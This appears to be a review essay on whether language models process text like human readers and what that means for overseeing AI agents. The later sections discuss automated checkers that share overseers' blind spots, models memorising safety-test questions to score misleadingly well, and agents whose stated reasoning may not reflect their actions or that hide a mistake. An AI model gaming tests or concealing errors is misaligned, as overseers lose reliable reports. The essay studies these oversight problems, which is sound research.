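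*Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) is the nearest precedent with human data. A hundred people read passages that repeated up to three times and guessed the next word at various points. For one passage, GPT-2 small's accuracy correlated with theirs at 0.87 on the first reading, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. People improved a little with each repetition, whereas the model was almost perfect after seeing the passage once.

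From layer 6 of the model's 12 layers, many attention heads looked for an earlier occurrence of the current word and attended to the word that had followed it. To weaken this copying, the researchers added a bias to each head's attention scores that depends on how many tokens back (*k*) the earlier word is:

bias = *α* × *k*^(−exp(*β*))

A positive *α* shifts attention from distant words to recent ones. The researchers fitted *α* and *β* to the human guesses for one passage and tested the fitted values on the other four. Changing layer 6 raised the correlation by about 0.2 on repeated text and lowered it by only 0.03 on the first presentation.

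However, Vaidya and colleagues found some improvement whichever layer they changed, including layers before the copying began. Changing layer 6 also raised perplexity on ordinary stories by more than 40%. Without comparing this to another change that harms the model equally, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the copying heads. The human data were people's guesses, so the result may not hold for reading times.

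Other researchers have built the change into training. In *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024) gave each attention head its own rate of forgetting, and the model's surprisal fitted reading times better than a standard transformer's. Thamma and Heilbron found that a different form of forgetting made the fit worse. Retraining changes the whole model, so neither result is strong evidence about a particular feature.

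Guo and colleagues removed autoencoder features related to meaning from GPT-2 XL's states and tested how well the remaining information predicted fMRI responses. After refitting, the correlation fell from 0.304 to 0.194. They compared this effect with that of removing random features matched by number and by variance, but not by how much their removal harmed next-word prediction. They also did not recompute surprisal. The experiment is therefore evidence about what information the states contain, not how the model uses it.

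Some of Guo and colleagues' results are also inconsistent. They report that removing these features lowered the explained variance by 0.14, but the full set of features explained only 0.092. In a separate analysis, 50 predictors based on the features improved the log-likelihood of gaze durations in Provo by 24.7. They report this improvement as highly significant, but 50 predictors unrelated to gaze duration would typically improve the log-likelihood by about 25 on the data used to fit them.

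*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) applied stricter criteria to eight models and three sets of brain recordings. Removing information such as surprisal or sentence structure usually changed how well the models predicted the recordings, but the effects were not specific enough to support a claim about shared computation, a problem that matched controls are meant to detect.

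Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained BERT, GPT-2 and Llama models to become worse at predicting fMRI responses while staying equally good at predicting words. The control models had the same training, but with the brain scans shuffled so that they no longer matched the text. On a benchmark of more than 200 tests of linguistic ability, the models made worse at predicting fMRI responses did worse overall, though the results for GPT-2 were weaker and inconsistent.

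Merlin and Toneva conclude that linguistic competence requires alignment with the brain. A more modest explanation is that brain responses depend on meaning and grammar, so a model that discards everything useful for predicting those responses also discards information it needs for the tests of competence. That could happen even if the model and the brain use the information in completely different ways. Still, the study shows that researchers can change a model's fit to human data while holding its next-word prediction roughly constant, which is the hardest part of the proposed experiment.

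## What humanlike processing would mean for oversight

Some researchers expect models that match the brain more closely to be safer and more trustworthy. Merlin and Toneva mention this as one reason to study the match, but they tested linguistic ability, not safety. Better grammar in a model would not help people notice when it is about to make a harmful mistake, such as deleting the wrong files.

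Oversight means people checking, predicting and correcting what AI systems do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) similarly defines it as the mechanisms people use to monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Oversight is harder with AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, than with chatbots that answer one question at a time. Agents produce plans, actions and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them, so overseers would benefit from knowing in advance where an agent is likely to go wrong.

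### Why a resemblance might help

People often predict each other by imagining what they would do themselves. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, argue that people could predict an AI system with less mental effort if it were humanlike. Suppose a manager tells an agent to "cancel the orders for the printers that arrived late". Either the orders or the printers may have been late. If the agent misread instructions as people do, the manager could spot the ambiguity by rereading the sentence, and reword it.

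Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level systems, which are as accurate as people, from humanlike ones, which also make similar errors and are uncertain about similar things. Only these added similarities would help an overseer. But people differ from each other. When participants rated how supportive the statement "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was, the average was 69 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 22. A model that reproduced this spread would be humanlike, but an overseer could not reliably predict its answer from their own.

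Humanlike features might also make a model's internal state easier to interpret, because they would correspond to concepts that overseers already have. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, show how such a correspondence could be used. In their theory, an evaluator's feedback depends on what the evaluator believes happened:

feedback = sum over features of (believed strength of the feature × value the person gives it)

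Lang and Forré cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators saw the hand in front of the ball, thought it was holding the ball, and gave positive feedback. Developers who knew about this mistaken belief could credit the feedback to grasping instead of hovering. Lang and Forré suggest using an AI model's internal features to represent such beliefs, provided that a linear translation from those features into the person's concepts exists. Such a translation could exist even if the model computes the features by steps that no person uses.

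However, familiar names for a model's traits can be a poor guide to its behaviour. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained language models to follow one value at a time and measured how this changed their behaviour on up to 66 values. The similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted whether training on one would affect the other (a correlation of 0.05). The similarity between the model's internal activations when it applied the values was a better predictor (0.45). A program compared the descriptions, so people might have made better predictions, but they would have needed to know more than the names of the values.

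Psycholinguistic tests are useful to overseers whether or not a model processes text as people do. Hanna and Mueller, for example, used garden-path sentences to search for features in Pythia, and such a test is just as informative when a model handles the sentences differently from people.

### Evidence from representational alignment

Representational alignment is the degree to which a model's internal representations have the same structure as people's. For example, people judge a cat photo to be more similar to a dog photo than to a truck photo, and the model's vectors for the three photos may or may not show the same pattern. Most of the evidence that this alignment makes models more robust comes from vision.

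Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, start from a teacher who describes a new object to a student by answering questions of this kind. If the two disagree on a share *ε* of such comparisons, each answer conveys this much information, in bits:

information = 1 + *ε* log₂ *ε* + (1 − *ε*) log₂ (1 − *ε*)

An answer conveys 1 bit when there is no disagreement, 0.53 bits at 10% disagreement, and nothing at 50%. At 90% it conveys 0.53 bits again, because the student can reverse every answer. The theory therefore predicts that models with medium alignment will learn worst from a few examples.

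Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with over 425,000 similarity judgments from people and found a U-shaped relationship between alignment with those judgments and robustness. The most aligned models were the most robust, and those in the middle were the least. By one of three measures of alignment, the five most aligned models averaged 60% correct on photographs chosen because they fool most image classifiers, compared with 10% for the five in the middle and 31% for the five least aligned. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment is often sufficient for robustness but not necessary. The study compared existing models, which also differ in design and training, so it cannot establish that alignment caused the robustness.

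Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, provide stronger evidence because they directly changed how closely models align with people. They trained one model to imitate people's choices of the odd one out among three images, then used its judgments to fine-tune other vision models. Accuracy on the same kind of misleading photographs rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The correlation between the models' uncertainty and human response times also rose, from at most 0.18 to about 0.5 for comparisons between broad categories. An overseer who hesitates over an image could expect the model to be uncertain too, although the researchers did not ask people to predict the models' mistakes.

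A robust model need not be humanlike, though. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four image classifiers trained to resist tiny misleading changes to generate 1,008 images on which pairs of the classifiers disagreed. Each classifier matched individual people's choices about 50% of the time, while the majority choice of other participants matched them about 86% of the time. The 50% is partly a result of the design, because people chose between the two classifiers' answers and exactly one classifier in each pair had to match. A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust models that weren't used to generate the images. These models matched people's choices 67% of the time, while two people matched each other 81% of the time.

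There is much less evidence for models that process text. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) reports on multimodal language models, which handle images as well as text. Training them on dimensions of meaning derived from human behaviour brought their representations closer to brain data without reducing their general performance. Merlin and Toneva trained language models to predict brain responses better. These models did better than the control models on linguistic tests, but the original models still did better in some settings. Neither result shows that people would find the models easier to oversee.

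### Shared errors

An automated checker helps a human overseer most when the two miss different mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and the overseer misses 20 of them. One checker also misses 20, including 16 that the overseer missed. Another misses 30, but only 6 of those are among the overseer's 20. With the first checker, 16 mistakes get past both, and with the second only 6 do, although the second is less accurate. A checker that processes text like a person may well be like the first, missing many of the same mistakes as the overseer.

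Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this kind of overlap between language models. They built on a formula that corrects for agreement by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their chance agreement is 82%. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. Goel and colleagues used a version of this measure that also accounts for the probabilities the models assign to each answer, and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. When models graded other models' answers, they also favoured models similar to themselves, even after controlling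 for accuracy.

These results concern similarity between models, which may be connected to similarity to people. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine of the human-aligned vision models with their original versions, and in eight cases the aligned version had more in common with other models. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) also found that vision models more similar to the brain were more similar to each other. If the same is true of language models, making them all more humanlike would leave overseers with less varied models to use as checkers.

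At present, people and language models differ enough to correct many of each other's mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on 3,957 questions, including some about deception and unsafe plans. Groups of three people answered 62.5% correctly, and Claude Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly. The people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so always choosing the right source would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini.

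Nobody has found a reliable way to choose between people's answers and the model's. The methods Shi and colleagues tried did slightly worse on average than the better source alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 percentage points from combining the two. Showing people the model's suggestions can also make their errors more like the model's. In Shi and colleagues' study, groups without help were right on 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, while groups that saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right on only 20.6%. This comparison does not prove that the suggestions caused the difference, but it fits the familiar tendency to defer to machines.

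Whether humanlike processing is desirable depends partly on the model's job. An agent that does the work should be easy to predict, which favours resembling people, but the need for a checker to notice what people miss favours differing from them. Ying and colleagues make a related distinction between tasks, noting that copying human errors may be counterproductive where there is a correct answer, as in proving theorems.

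### Goals, honesty and misplaced trust

Even a perfect match to human reading times would not show that a model is honest, since dishonest people presumably slow down at "was" in the hiker sentence just as honest people do. Neither reading times nor surprisal can show what the model will do when it has a task, access to files and a reason to hide a mistake. Reading experiments are even less informative about a plan carried out over hundreds of actions.

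A resemblance could also make people trust a system too much. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced software developers assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan. People told that a model "reads like a person" could easily make the same mistake and conclude that it also reasons like one or wants the same things. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but overseers who expect humanlike errors would have less reason to look for other kinds.

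### Can low surprisal reveal memorised text?

A difference between a model and human readers can also be useful to overseers. If a model gives a high probability to a rare word that people cannot guess, it may have memorised the passage. Memorising the questions in a safety test may give a model a misleadingly good score. But a high probability alone is weak evidence of memorisation, since the model may know more facts than the readers. That could be how Llama 3 predicted the astronomer's name.

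Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, developed a better test of whether a model has memorised a passage. They used a small language model to find words that are hard to predict from the passage, hid one such word at a time, and asked a larger model to restore it. They counted a passage of fiction as memorised if the larger model restored at least two words. The test works even when a company does not reveal its model's probabilities.

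Half of the fiction passages came from popular books that the models had probably seen, and the rest came from books published after the models' training data ended. About 82% of the passages the test flagged for GPT-4 were from the popular books. The test found up to 64% of the popular-book passages when it relied on the small model to choose the words. It was less reliable for news articles, where 65% of the flagged articles were ones GPT-4 had allegedly memorised, and it found 44% of the allegedly memorised articles. Some of the successes with fiction may come from reviews and summaries of popular books, which also mention the characters' names.

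The test compares a large model with a small one, so it needs no human data. People's guesses could replace the small model's predictions, but they would be expensive to collect, and people who had read the book might remember the words too.

### Training on gaze and reading times

Developers could also try to make models more humanlike by training them on human reading data. They already train chatbots using reward models, which predict the responses people will prefer. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, added eye-tracking information to a reward model, and its predictions became more accurate. However, this information came from programs that predict eye movements, not from people reading those responses. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) provides real eye movements from people reading language models' responses and compares them with the models' attention patterns.

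Predicting people's preferences more accurately does not necessarily improve oversight, because people sometimes prefer a response for the wrong reasons. The evaluators of the robot hand would have given the same feedback no matter how accurately a model predicted it.

Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, trained GPT-2 models directly on gaze durations. Their method adjusts the model to increase

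−(average squared error of the predicted reading times) − *λ* × (divergence from the original model)

where *λ* sets how strongly the method discourages changes to the model's predictions. With *λ* at zero, training on one corpus increased the fit gain on another by 2 to 37%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because they use the best point that each model reached on the test data. The models generally became worse at predicting text, and slightly worse at distinguishing grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. A higher *λ* reduced the damage but also the improvement in fit. The researchers wanted better models of readers and did not test whether the trained models were safer.

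Training a model on reading times also makes them less useful as a test. If a model fits reading times without having seen any, the fit is some evidence that its predictions resemble a reader's. After training on reading times, a good fit may show only that the training worked. During Kiegeland and colleagues' training, the regression came to rely more on surprisal and less on word length. That would happen if the model had started giving long words a higher surprisal, which it could do without processing sentences as people do.

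Good results on another corpus show that the model has not just memorised particular reading times, but it may still have learned a shortcut that works for reading times in general. A stricter test would use a different kind of human data that the model has not been trained on, such as the N400 brain response or answers to comprehension questions.

### From GPT-2 to deployed agents

Most of the reading studies used GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models without instruction tuning. A few included tuned models or models with about 70 billion parameters. The agents that people now have to oversee are far more capable, follow instructions, use software tools and often reason at length before they act. Outsiders usually cannot access these agents' internal states, so they could not repeat many of the experiments on layers and features.

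Long reasoning is probably the most important difference. Surprisal comes from one pass through the model for each token of a fixed text, while an agent's decision may depend on thousands of tokens it generated itself. In Amouyal and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 answered garden-path questions much better when it could think for longer. If an overseer had concluded from GPT-5's quick answers that it misreads these sentences as people do, they would have predicted its slower answers badly. Reading the reasoning does not solve the problem, because it may not reflect what drove the agent's actions, as Mitchell and colleagues point out.

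Some conclusions from the small models still apply. A good fit to reading times cannot show how a model of any size works. Larger models also have longer internal vectors, which makes comparison with untrained networks more important. The newest models are probably even further ahead of readers at predicting names and other rare words, though this is untested. But there is little reason to expect the best-fitting layers to be in the same place, or the features found in Pythia to have the same function in a deployed agent.

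The vision results are even less certain to hold for agents that work with text. A more direct test would compare two versions of an agent that are equally accurate but differ in how closely their errors resemble people's. Overseers would see some of each version's work, predict where it would fail next, and then try to find its mistakes. If humanlike errors are easier to predict but harder to catch, the experiment would measure both effects.
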